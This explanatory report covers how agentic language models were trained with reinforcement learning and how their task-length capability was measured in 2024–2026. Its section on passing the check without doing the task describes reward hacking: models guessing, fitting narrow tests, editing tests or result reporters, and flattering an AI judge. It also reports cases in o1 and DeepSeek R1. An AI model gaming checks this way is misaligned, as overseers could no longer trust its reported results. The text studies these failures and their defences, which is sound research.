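Better reliability is valuable for agentic systems in any case. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal. The model could write the winning programs but couldn't produce or identify them reliably enough within the contest's limit. A system has even less opportunity to try each step of a long task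 hundreds of times.

Greater reliability may also carry over to unfamiliar problems. A 2025 study by Google DeepMind and several universities, described in Understanding AI, compared RL with training on examples. On unfamiliar problems, models that learned from examples got worse as training continued, while models trained with RL did almost as well as on familiar ones.

### Passing the check without doing the task

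An automatic check measures something that usually goes with success, such as a matching answer or a passed test. A model can sometimes produce that result without doing what its developers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. It can happen in several ways:

- **Guessing.** DeepSeek's science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess earned the reward between 12.5% and 25% of the time. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess.
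- **Fitting the tests.** Suppose a program should recognize prime numbers, and the tests try only 7, 10 and 13. A program that calls every odd number prime passes all three.
- **Collecting partial credit.** NVIDIA rewarded code for the share of tests it passed, which gives a model something to learn from before it can solve the whole problem. But if most of the right outputs are "no", a program that always prints "no" earns most of the reward.
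- **Interfering with the check.** A system that can edit files might change the tests or the program that reports their results.
- **Pleasing a judge.** If another model grades the work, a confident tone or a longer answer may raise the score even though the work is no better.

RL can make such shortcuts more common. Suppose two of eight programs pass the tests, one because it solves the problem and the other because it contains a list of the expected outputs. GRPO gives both an advantage of +1.73. If programs with the list always pass and real attempts pass one time in five, further training will favour the list. The model's score will rise while it gets less practice at solving the problem, so a high training score is not enough to show that a model has gained a practical skill.

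OpenAI reported seeing "interesting instances of reward hacking" when it tested o1 for safety. DeepSeek had the same problem with its preference models. It used them in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because training R1 with them for longer led it to exploit them. DeepSeek also gave the preferred and rejected responses in the preference models' training data similar lengths, so that the models wouldn't learn to favour long answers.

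Developers can make shortcuts harder by improving the check. DeepSeek collected about 7,700 programming contest problems that had no public tests and had a language model write programs to generate tests for them. The team discarded any test that known correct solutions failed, then kept only the remaining tests that exposed errors in known wrong solutions. A new kind of mistake could still get through.

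Writing is much harder to check. Guo and colleagues had no dependable automatic reward for it, so they relied on human-annotated examples and ran RL for only a few hundred steps.

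## 2025 and 2026: training models for tasks that last hours

R1 learned from problems that it could answer in a single response, without using tools. Fixing a software project or researching a market can take hundreds of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. In early 2025, developers began to publish details of models trained by trial and error on whole sequences of actions. Several barriers from earlier work on video games returned, including sparse rewards, credit assignment and the difficulty of gathering experience.

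### Computer use and deep research

Two OpenAI products are the first well-documented cases. The Computer-Using Agent, released in January 2025, works from screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard. OpenAI built it by combining GPT-4o's ability to interpret images with reasoning learned through RL. It completed 38.1% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, while people completed 72.4%.

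Deep research, which followed in February, browses the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report with citations. According to OpenAI's system card, the company created new browsing tasks to teach the model to search, click, scroll, read files and run Python code. Some tasks had a definite answer. For others, a reasoning model graded the report against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good report should meet.

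WebGPT had attempted much the same job in 2021, but its developers left RL out of the final system because it added so little. OpenAI now relied on RL for this kind of work, though it published no comparison separating the effect of the training from the effect of starting with a much stronger model.

### From one response to many steps

The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) formally defines the difference between the two kinds of training. Below, s is the situation, o is what the model observes of it, a is an action, t is the step number and g is the discount factor.

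| | Single response | Agentic task |
|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | The prompt | An observation oₜ, which may show only part of the situation sₜ |
| What it can do | Write text | Write text or act, for example by running a command |
| What happens next | The episode ends | The environment moves to a new situation, which depends on sₜ and aₜ |
| What training maximizes | The average of r(a) | The average of Σ gᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) |

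The right-hand column describes a partially observable Markov decision process. A model fixing a bug sees only the project files it has opened and the output of the commands it has run, and it has to remember or rediscover anything it learned earlier.

The formula allows a reward at every step, but many systems give only one. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), for example, the model receives a score between 0 and 1 after its last turn. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers typically set the discount factor to 1 when the reward comes only at the end. The effective horizon then has no limit, so nothing reduces the noise that later actions add to the result of an earlier one.

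GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task, needs little change to work in this setting. The update skips text from the environment, such as web page contents, so the model learns only from what it wrote.

### Building environments in bulk

A maths problem needs only a question and an answer, but a programming task also needs a copy of the project, the right versions of its software libraries, a place to run commands and tests that check the result. Setting this up by hand would be far too slow, so developers automated it.

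*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a system that builds training environments from real problems reported on GitHub. It takes a snapshot of the project and tries to build a working copy in an isolated container, which succeeds 70% of the time across eight programming languages. The model can then read and edit files and run commands, and the project's tests determine its reward. The computing cluster can run over 10,000 of these environments at once.

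DeepSeek also generated environments for other kinds of work. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports over 1,800 environments and 85,000 prompts. For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI collected more than 3,000 real tools and invented over 20,000 others. It simulated the users and many of the tools, and used a language model to select successful attempts as training examples. A simulated tool costs little to run, but it may return results that the real tool never would, similar to the inventory errors in Dreamer 4's world model.

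*Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), on a web research system from the Chinese company Alibaba, warns that live services keep changing, which makes learning unstable. Every call also costs money, which makes large-scale exploration too expensive.

Generated tasks have to be possible, or the model gets no reward however well it does. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) generated travel-planning tasks by choosing a route and dates, checking in a database that a valid trip existed, and then having a language model write the request. They made tasks harder by adding constraints, such as a budget or a preferred type of accommodation.

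Many long tasks have no single right answer, so the environment also needs a rubric. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reproduce machine-learning research by reading a paper and writing the code for its experiments. One program collected papers from major conferences, and another generated a rubric from each paper and its official code. The model couldn't open the official code, because copying it would have been the easiest way to score well.

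A language model also graded the results. To save money, the team used a free model in place of the benchmark's official judge, together with its generated rubrics. GPT-5 scored 60.7 with this combination, compared with 52.3 with the official judge and human-written rubrics. Both combinations ranked the three models tested in the same order, but a more generous grader may more often reward work that looks better than it is.

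### Getting the first successes

On a long task, every attempt can earn a reward of zero, as happened in Montezuma's Revenge. So developers usually start by training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts. Tongyi DeepResearch adds an earlier stage, called mid-training, in which the model learns from many varied examples of agents at work. The reasoning is that an ordinary pretrained model has seen little of this behaviour and would otherwise have to learn it at the same time as learning to do what users want.

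In *Environments as Scaffold*, Yuan, Jin and Cao (2026) changed the environment instead of the model's starting point. They used a text game about school science experiments and a test of tool use. In the first half of training, the environment sometimes suggested an action, such as entering the laboratory, near the start of an attempt. In the second half, it gave extra information later in the attempt, for example that part of a circuit still had no power.

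They compared this with ordinary training for two sizes of model and three RL algorithms. Average scores in the normal environments, without hints, rose by 2.8 percentage points. But one model's score on requests that lacked essential information fell from 41% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it learned from the hints to follow cues when it should have asked a question.

### Slow attempts and idle machines

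Attempts at a long task vary greatly in length. Suppose eight machines each run one attempt, and seven finish in 10 minutes while the last takes two hours. If training waits for all eight, the machines work for only 190 of the 960 available machine-minutes, or about 20%.

A time limit doesn't fully solve this. Liu and colleagues stopped attempts after a fixed period, such as two hours, so most ended at the same time. The attempts then waited in a long queue for the judge while the machines that had run them sat idle. The team used the idle machines to start the next round of attempts and carried unfinished ones over.

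An asynchronous system keeps generating attempts while training updates the model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes such a system and two problems its designers had to reduce. Short attempts finish first, so they can be overrepresented in the training data. Long attempts may come from a version of the model that is already several updates old. OpenAI Five's training slowed when its data was only a few minutes out of date, and an attempt at a research task can last hours.

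*DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a training method that ignores a failed attempt if the current model has become much less likely to produce it, but keeps successful attempts regardless of age. The reasoning is that a model benefits most from correcting its own mistakes, while correcting mistakes it no longer makes can destabilize it.

The other fix is needed because DeepSeek's models have many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them may choose different sub-networks for the same text, and training then adjusts weights that had nothing to do with the result. DeepSeek therefore records the choices made during generation and reuses them in training, which it found crucial for stability.

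### Finding the decisive action

Suppose a model succeeds at a research task 30% of the time. In one attempt, a good search raises its chance of success to 80%, but the model then misreads a table and fails. Before rescaling, GRPO gives every action in the attempt, including the good search, an advantage of 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. With an accurate forecast of success at every step, the search would get 0.8 − 0.3 = +0.5 and the misreading would get 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

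Jiang and colleagues found that the gap between GRPO's fixed baseline and the model's real chances of success widened as they allowed more turns. GRPO's reward sometimes collapsed during training. PPO was more stable because it has a second network that makes forecasts, but it learned slowly while that network was still inaccurate.

Their own method estimates the value of each step by comparing it with steps from successful attempts. An existing language model turns every situation and action into a list of numbers, so that two differently worded searches for the same fact end up close together. Actions that resemble those in successful attempts get higher scores. The method then combines this step-level advantage with GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt:

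advantage = (whole-attempt advantage + w · step advantage) / (1 + w)

Suppose a failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58 and a useful search in it scores +1. If w is 0.5, the search's total advantage is −0.08, so training barely discourages it.

A model with 7 billion weights trained with this method averaged 44.1% on questions that require searching, compared with 40.5% for PPO and 39.5% for GRPO. The method's results varied less between training runs than GRPO's, and the extra calculation took under 1% of training time. But the step scores are biased, because an action can resemble those in successful attempts without having helped.

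*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) compares attempts that begin identically and then diverge. Suppose eight attempts share their first three steps. Four then check the customer's order, and three of those succeed. The other four skip the check, and one succeeds. The overall success rate is 0.5, so checking gets an advantage of 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25 and skipping gets 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. The method needs no forecasting network, but it works only if several attempts pass through exactly the same steps.

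Li and Cai also wanted to teach models to recover from mistakes. In tests of a model with 8 billion weights that lacked their training, 84% of attempts contained at least one error, and the model later repaired only 19% of its errors. In the calculation from 2023, repairing 19% of errors would lower a 1% error rate per step only to about 0.8%.

Their program looks for the point where an attempt took a worse path than another or began to repeat itself. It restores the environment from a saved state, much as Go-Explore did with Atari games. A stronger model supplies a hint, and the weaker model continues from there. Before updating the weaker model, the program deletes the hint, so the model has to learn to recover without it.

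| Training of the 8-billion-weight model | Average score on two tool-use benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None of the RL training below | 39.6 |
| Standard policy-gradient method | 41.3 |
| With credit from shared beginnings | 43.2 |
| With recovery practice as well | 45.4 |

The model's ability to recover from errors improved less than these scores suggest. The share of errors it repaired was only about 2.5 percentage points higher than with the standard method, and most still went uncorrected. Another language model identified the errors, and its mistakes could affect these rates.

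### Learning in pieces

Liu and colleagues' research tasks could take more than 12 hours and produced records too long for the model's context window. They cut each record into overlapping pieces. Every piece began with the task and the model's reading of the paper, followed by as much of the later work as would fit.

The model first imitated attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It then trained with RL in three stages, with time limits of two, four and six hours. The scores below are on PaperBench, a benchmark in which models try to reproduce 20 research papers.

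| Training so far | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| General imitation training | 38.6 |
| Imitation of long attempts, cut into pieces | 55.9 |
| RL with a two-hour limit | 57.3 |
| RL with a four-hour limit | 58.7 |
| RL with a six-hour limit | 62.6 |

Imitation contributed 17 of the 24 points gained. It also raised the average number of turns from 115 to 733 and the working time from 1.5 to 8.9 hours, so much of the model's persistence came from copying a stronger model. The final score was below Claude's 69.8. RL added nearly seven points. Each stage continued from the previous one, so some of the improvement that the team attributes to longer limits may come from extra training.

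RL had much smaller effects on other tasks. The model solved 314 of 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, up from 304, and eight of 48 in a test of command-line work, up from seven. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

### Which training choices matter

Most of these studies introduce a new method and compare it with older ones. Wu and colleagues instead varied one choice at a time on TravelPlanner, a benchmark where a model uses six search tools to plan a trip. A plan succeeds only if it satisfies every constraint.

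They tested several rewards. The all-or-nothing reward counts only complete success, while the detailed reward also gives credit for each constraint the plan satisfies. The staged reward begins with detailed rewards and ends with all-or-nothing ones.

| Size of model | After imitation | All-or-nothing | Detailed | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 6.9% | 33.8% | 33.1% | 34.9% |
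| 3 billion | 12.2% | 46.6% | 47.0% | 49.9% |
| 7 billion | 19.7% | 60.9% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the outcome is insufficient, but at every model size, models trained this way scored within about three points of those trained with the best reward. A model's size and whether it was trained with RL made a much bigger difference than the choice of reward.

The choice of tasks also mattered. The 3-billion-weight model reached 49.9% when trained on a mix of easy, medium and hard tasks but only 25.9% when trained on hard ones alone, because it succeeded too rarely to learn much. Increasing the number of tasks from 100 to 1,000 raised its score by 12 points. Increasing it to 2,000 added less than a point and lowered the model's accuracy on unfamiliar search questions from 35.0% to 32.2%.

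More elaborate exploration methods helped the smallest model but not the largest. One of them took 547 GPU-hours to train the 7-billion-weight model, compared with 368 for GRPO, and scored 4.5 points lower. Tool failures made little difference at rates up to 5%, but performance dropped noticeably at 10%.

The detailed reward produced the best travel planner, but that model's accuracy on unfamiliar search questions fell to 36.7%, from 41.9% after imitation training. A model rewarded for satisfying whole groups of constraints scored 58.9% on travel planning and 42.9% on the search questions.

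These results may not carry over to tasks that last for hours. The successful examples the models imitated averaged only nine tool calls, and the largest model had 7 billion weights. Credit assignment could matter much more over 700 turns than over nine.

### Working beyond the context window

A model can complete a long task with a short context window if its scaffold keeps the right information. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) separate three things that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task requires (its horizon), how much text a model can consider at once (context length), and whether information remains available in later steps or sessions (long-term memory).

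Compaction is one way to do this. When the window is nearly full, the model summarizes its work and continues in a new window with only the summary. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from November 2025, as its first model trained to work across several windows in this way. The company reported that the model could use millions of tokens on one task and had worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests.

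Each summary can lose something important. If a context window holds 200,000 tokens and each summary takes up 10,000, a task of two million tokens requires ten compactions. A crucial detail with a 95% chance of surviving each one has only a 60% chance of surviving all ten. Training on complete tasks can help, because summaries that leave out something essential lead to failures, and training makes such summaries less likely.

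External memory keeps details outside the context, such as in files the model can read later. In September 2025, Anthropic released a memory tool along with software that removes old tool results from the context. On an internal test of search tasks, removing old results improved Claude's performance by 29%, and adding the memory tool raised the improvement to 39%. But external memory only works if the model saves the right information and retrieves it when needed.

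Developers can also divide a task among several copies of a model, each with its own context window. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, can direct up to 100 of these sub-agents, which together may make 1,500 tool calls. The company trained only the coordinator and kept the sub-agents' weights fixed, so that it didn't have to work out how much each agent had contributed to a result.

Early in training, Moonshot AI gave the coordinator a bonus for using sub-agents, because otherwise it tended to do everything itself. The company later phased out the bonus. It also measured time by the slowest sub-agent, so splitting a task unevenly saved little time. If three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30 steps and the coordinator takes five, the task counts as 35 steps, although the system performs 57.

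Moonshot AI reported that K2.5 finished some tasks up to 4.5 times faster with sub-agents. On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure facts online, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone, 74.9% with context management and 78.4% with sub-agents, so most of the improvement did not require sub-agents.

### Model or scaffold?

The K2.5 scores come from the same model, so it is unclear how much of the success on long tasks is due to the scaffold. For example, a model might solve 63% of a set of puzzles with the standard scaffold that testers use to compare models from different developers, but solve all of them with a scaffold that uses the context-management features of the model's developer.

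The extra 37 points can't have come from better weights, but that doesn't mean the scaffold supplied 37% of the skill. If an older model solved almost none of the puzzles with the standard scaffold, models would have improved greatly even without the better scaffold's features. To separate the two effects, the testers would also have to try the older model with the better scaffold. If it still scored close to zero, the features would be useful only to a model that was already strong.

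Training makes this separation harder. A model trained to work with compaction may do badly without it, even though its developers could have trained it to manage another way. A standard scaffold is fair in that it gives every model the same help, but it may understate the performance a company's customers will get.

Scaffolds can also make up for a model's specific weaknesses. Liu and colleagues required their model to read the paper and stopped it from declaring early on that the task was finished. Chen and colleagues conclude that the scaffold is often what limits task length, and call the division between model and scaffold one of the field's main unsolved measurement problems.

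### The cost of long tasks

Generating long attempts takes a lot of computation. An update that used 100 tasks, with eight six-hour attempts at each, would require 4,800 hours of running time. An update on maths problems with the same number of attempts would need far less, since each attempt is a single response.

The model also has to handle a growing history. If each of 100 turns adds 1,000 tokens, a model that reprocesses the full history at every turn reads about five million tokens in total. Storing earlier calculations in a KV cache means it only has to process the 100,000 new ones, but the cache takes up a lot of fast, expensive memory.

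*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* calls these computing and storage demands the main obstacle to cheaper deployment. Its model needs 890 bytes per token for the largest part of the cache, about a quarter of what its predecessor needed. A million-token history would therefore take up 0.89 gigabytes, compared with nearly 390 gigabytes at the rate of DeepSeek's first model.

Processing a long history now takes less computation too. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small component selects 2,048 earlier tokens that seem relevant, or less than 2% of a 128,000-token history, and the main network processes only those. The small component still has to scan the whole history, but it uses much less computation per token than the main network.

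### More computation for reinforcement learning

DeepSeek spent more than 10% as much on post-training for V3.2, including RL, as it did on pretraining. It argued that other open models were falling behind partly because their developers spent too little at this stage. V3.2 also benefited from new data and changes to its training methods, so its results don't show what the extra spending achieved by itself.

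Xiaomi's evidence is more direct. As it increased RL on programming tasks, its model also improved at other agentic tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that training on more tasks eventually hurt performance on unfamiliar questions. But they trained a small model only on travel planning, whereas Xiaomi drew its programming tasks from many real projects. Additional training probably transfers better when the tasks are more varied, though neither study tested this directly.

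### What developers disclose

*QUEST* (2026) provides an open recipe for training research agents, which other researchers can check by repeating it. The recipe covers how to generate tasks, manage context and combine the training stages. The largest model has 35 billion weights, and the paper claims the best overall results among recent open agents on eight benchmarks.

OpenAI says much less. Its announcements of deep research and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max describe the general approach and the results, but not the number of training tasks, the amount of computation or the details of the algorithm. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these systems depended on new methods or on using methods other developers had already published at a larger scale.

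DeepSeek's September 2026 report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, makes the second explanation plausible. It says the model's post-training "introduces no algorithmic innovation" and attributes the important changes to data, tasks and environments. DeepSeek released the model's weights. It says the model matches leading closed models on most benchmarks but falls short on scientific work that requires expert knowledge. It also claims the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, but that figure depends on which tasks DeepSeek counted.

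## 2025 and 2026: measuring how long a task agents can finish

A success rate like DeepSeek's 95% is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the tasks were. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, it used this approach to compare six years of models on a single scale, which it calls the time horizon. The measure became very influential, and people soon drew conclusions from it that went beyond what METR had claimed.

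### Timing people, then testing models

Models improve so quickly that most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, and scores on an old benchmark can't be compared with scores on its replacement. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem by combining three sets of tasks and placing them on a common scale, the time a person needs to do the work. The easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. The hardest, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

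METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled contractors, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours (√(1 × 4)). For tasks without reliable timings, it uses estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times in a scaffold that gives it tools, with limits on time and tokens.
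3. Programs and human reviewers look for attempts that passed the automatic check by cheating, and METR rescores them.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

The curve is logistic, which means that it falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks toward 0% on very long ones. If t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b is how steeply success falls, the curve is

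P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 1/2. METR's 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

The time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. OpenAI said GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked for more than 24 hours in internal tests, but METR's first estimate of its 50% horizon was under three hours. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people or models could solve them separately.

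### Does each minute bring the same risk?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length: a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. This is the arithmetic of accumulating errors again, with minutes in place of steps. Success then halves with every additional h minutes:

P(success) = 0.5^(t/h)

Under Ord's model, the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon, because 0.5^0.32 is 0.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's original readings for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. That is a ratio of 0.09, less than a third of the predicted value.

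A logistic curve through those two readings has a steepness of about 0.58, and differs from Ord's model at both ends:

| Human time | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 93 minutes | 80% | 66% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 19 hours | 6% | 31% |

Opus 4.5 therefore failed more short tasks than a constant rate predicts, while the fitted curve gives it a better chance on very long ones. This would happen if some tasks were much harder for the model than others of the same length. Suppose that its success rate halves every 1,000 minutes on half of all tasks, and every 20 minutes on the other half. Each half would fit Ord's model. Together, they give a 50% horizon of 83 minutes and an 80% horizon of 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.17.

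METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near its horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failure were equally likely on all of them, nearly all would have had mixed results, since six attempts with a 50% chance of success will all succeed or all fail only 3% of the time.

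Ord's model may still describe how a system fails within one kind of task, but it's a poor way to convert a 50% horizon into an 80% one. For Opus 4.5, it gives an 80% horizon that is more than three times too long.

### From four minutes to a working week

The values in this table are 50% horizons:

| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
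| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week | New set of tasks |

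The first five rows come from a revision that METR (2026) published in January. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy Lee (2026), gives the figures for Opus 4.6. METR added Mythos Preview in May and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The last row is from METR's November update, which The Information reported and Faisal (2026) relayed in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

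The intervals get wider because the tests have too few hard tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as ones it solves to estimate its horizon. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the data did little to rule out a much higher horizon. METR's David Rein stressed how noisy the estimate was, and Lee concluded in April that the apparent acceleration of the previous few months might be real or a statistical artifact.

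### Two revisions and a moving trend

In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and replaced the software that ran the tests. It removed or changed tasks that had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR had human timings for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the others.

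The new tasks lowered the horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, which made growth look faster even though the models hadn't changed. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
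| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The starting year affects the trend even more than the tasks do. Horizons would grow less than fourfold in a year at the rate since 2019, but 17-fold at the rate since 2024. METR used its old estimates for models from before 2023 in both versions of the trend since 2019, which helps explain why that trend's figure didn't change.

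The new software also affected some results. On the original tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes with the old software to 78 with the new, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6. METR thinks the old scaffold probably suited these two models slightly better. For Opus 4.5, the change was small compared with the uncertainty in either estimate.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise in the data too closely. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which used METR's data file as of October, lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours. METR's earlier estimates for that model were 4.8 and then 5.3 hours, so the estimates have been stable considering how wide their intervals are.

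METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update added much longer tasks and some that were more open-ended. According to Faisal, horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. That is slower than the January estimate for models since 2024 but faster than the one for models since 2023, so it doesn't clearly show that the trend has sped up or slowed down.

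### Whose working time?

The writer Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure is almost no guide to whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. One of his objections is that the timings come from a very small, biased sample drawn from METR's peers.

METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Their background answers doubts about their competence but doesn't make them representative. METR also accepts that its times are probably too long, because the contractors start each task with little context, like new employees, and someone who already knows a project could finish sooner. It therefore advises reading a two-hour horizon as two hours of a newcomer's work.

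If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. Errors that grow with task length would distort the trend. Suppose the times for short tasks are right, but tasks that METR estimates at ten hours really take five. Progress from a ten-minute horizon to a ten-hour one would look like a factor of 60, or about six doublings, when the true factor was 30, or about five. The shortage of human timings for long tasks is therefore a more serious problem for forecasts than the contractors' lack of context.

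Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he cites METR's own list of how they differ from ordinary work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for judgment. No task involves other autonomous agents, few meaningfully limit resources, and few punish a mistake severely. A model can therefore try something, see it fail and start again, which is much less useful in work where a failed attempt could delete a customer's data.

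METR agrees with much of this. It found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests scored it. METR's *Notes* gives an example from March 2026, in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes by recent systems that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A system that passed 80% of the tests might therefore produce acceptable work only about 40% of the time, at least without feedback from a person.

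METR responds that the trend applies more generally than the horizon lengths do. In other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. A horizon of several hours in programming therefore doesn't imply a similar horizon in law or management, though it is some evidence that systems are improving there too. Measuring horizons in other fields also requires tasks with measurable success, so this evidence is weaker for work in which people disagree about what counts as a good result.

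### Is 50% too easy?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected to the excitement over Mythos Preview. Some people had said it "broke" METR's graph, but he pointed out that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the existing tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He considers reliability the central weakness of such systems and thinks a graph based on a 50% success rate doesn't address it.

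Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what a company can safely hand over to an agent. The success rate a company needs depends on how long the work takes to check and whether failures can be undone. A system that completes a two-day programming task half the time can still save a lot of work if a person can check the result in ten minutes. Even 95% may be too low if checking takes as long as doing the job, or if a failure can't be undone.

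METR says it can't measure a 99% horizon properly because this would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Faulty tasks would also distort the result. If 1% were broken, a perfect system would score only 99%, and researchers couldn't tell a system's rare mistakes from faults in the tasks.

METR expects the trend at higher reliability to look similar, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. But the 80% horizon is still much shorter. When Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models had reached.

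### Tasks that require judgment

In the November update, METR tried to measure some of the work that the older tasks left out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's account of two such tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

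These results are consistent with how models were trained. METR's original tasks and reinforcement learning with automatic checks both needed a program to recognize success, so models may have improved fastest on the kind of work METR measured. The evaluation-design task resembles deciding what to study in AI research, where no test can show at the time whether the researcher chose well.

Two tasks are too few to establish how far judgment lags behind, though. METR's staff know a great deal about evaluations and may have a high standard for calling a new one useful. It would help to know how often they would approve designs by human researchers from outside METR. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding would require much more work.

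### Research work at OpenAI

OpenAI has also estimated how often its agents complete real assignments from its own researchers without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

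Agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time when writing inference software, which runs a finished model for its users. Between August and October, they completed 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analytical tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

Agents did better at communication than at coding. This is surprising if models are best at work that a program can check, because code is usually easier to test than a written summary. One possible reason is that OpenAI counted tasks finished without intervention, and a researcher may accept an adequate summary but has to step in when code doesn't run. OpenAI also warned that seemingly complete work can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

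The company still describes human researchers as central and says agents have trouble with research judgment, planning experiments and producing reliable results. Coding agents can also be expensive. Median daily spending on them was $2,400 in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile spent $23,000.

OpenAI's success rates allow a rough comparison with METR's horizons. The estimates in the last two rows come from drawing METR's type of curve through the two success rates for each month, with the groups of tasks placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

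| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On this estimate, the 50% horizon in October was about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours METR reported for the strongest models. It doubled about every five months, slower than METR's 3.6 months but still fast. The 80% horizon hardly changed.

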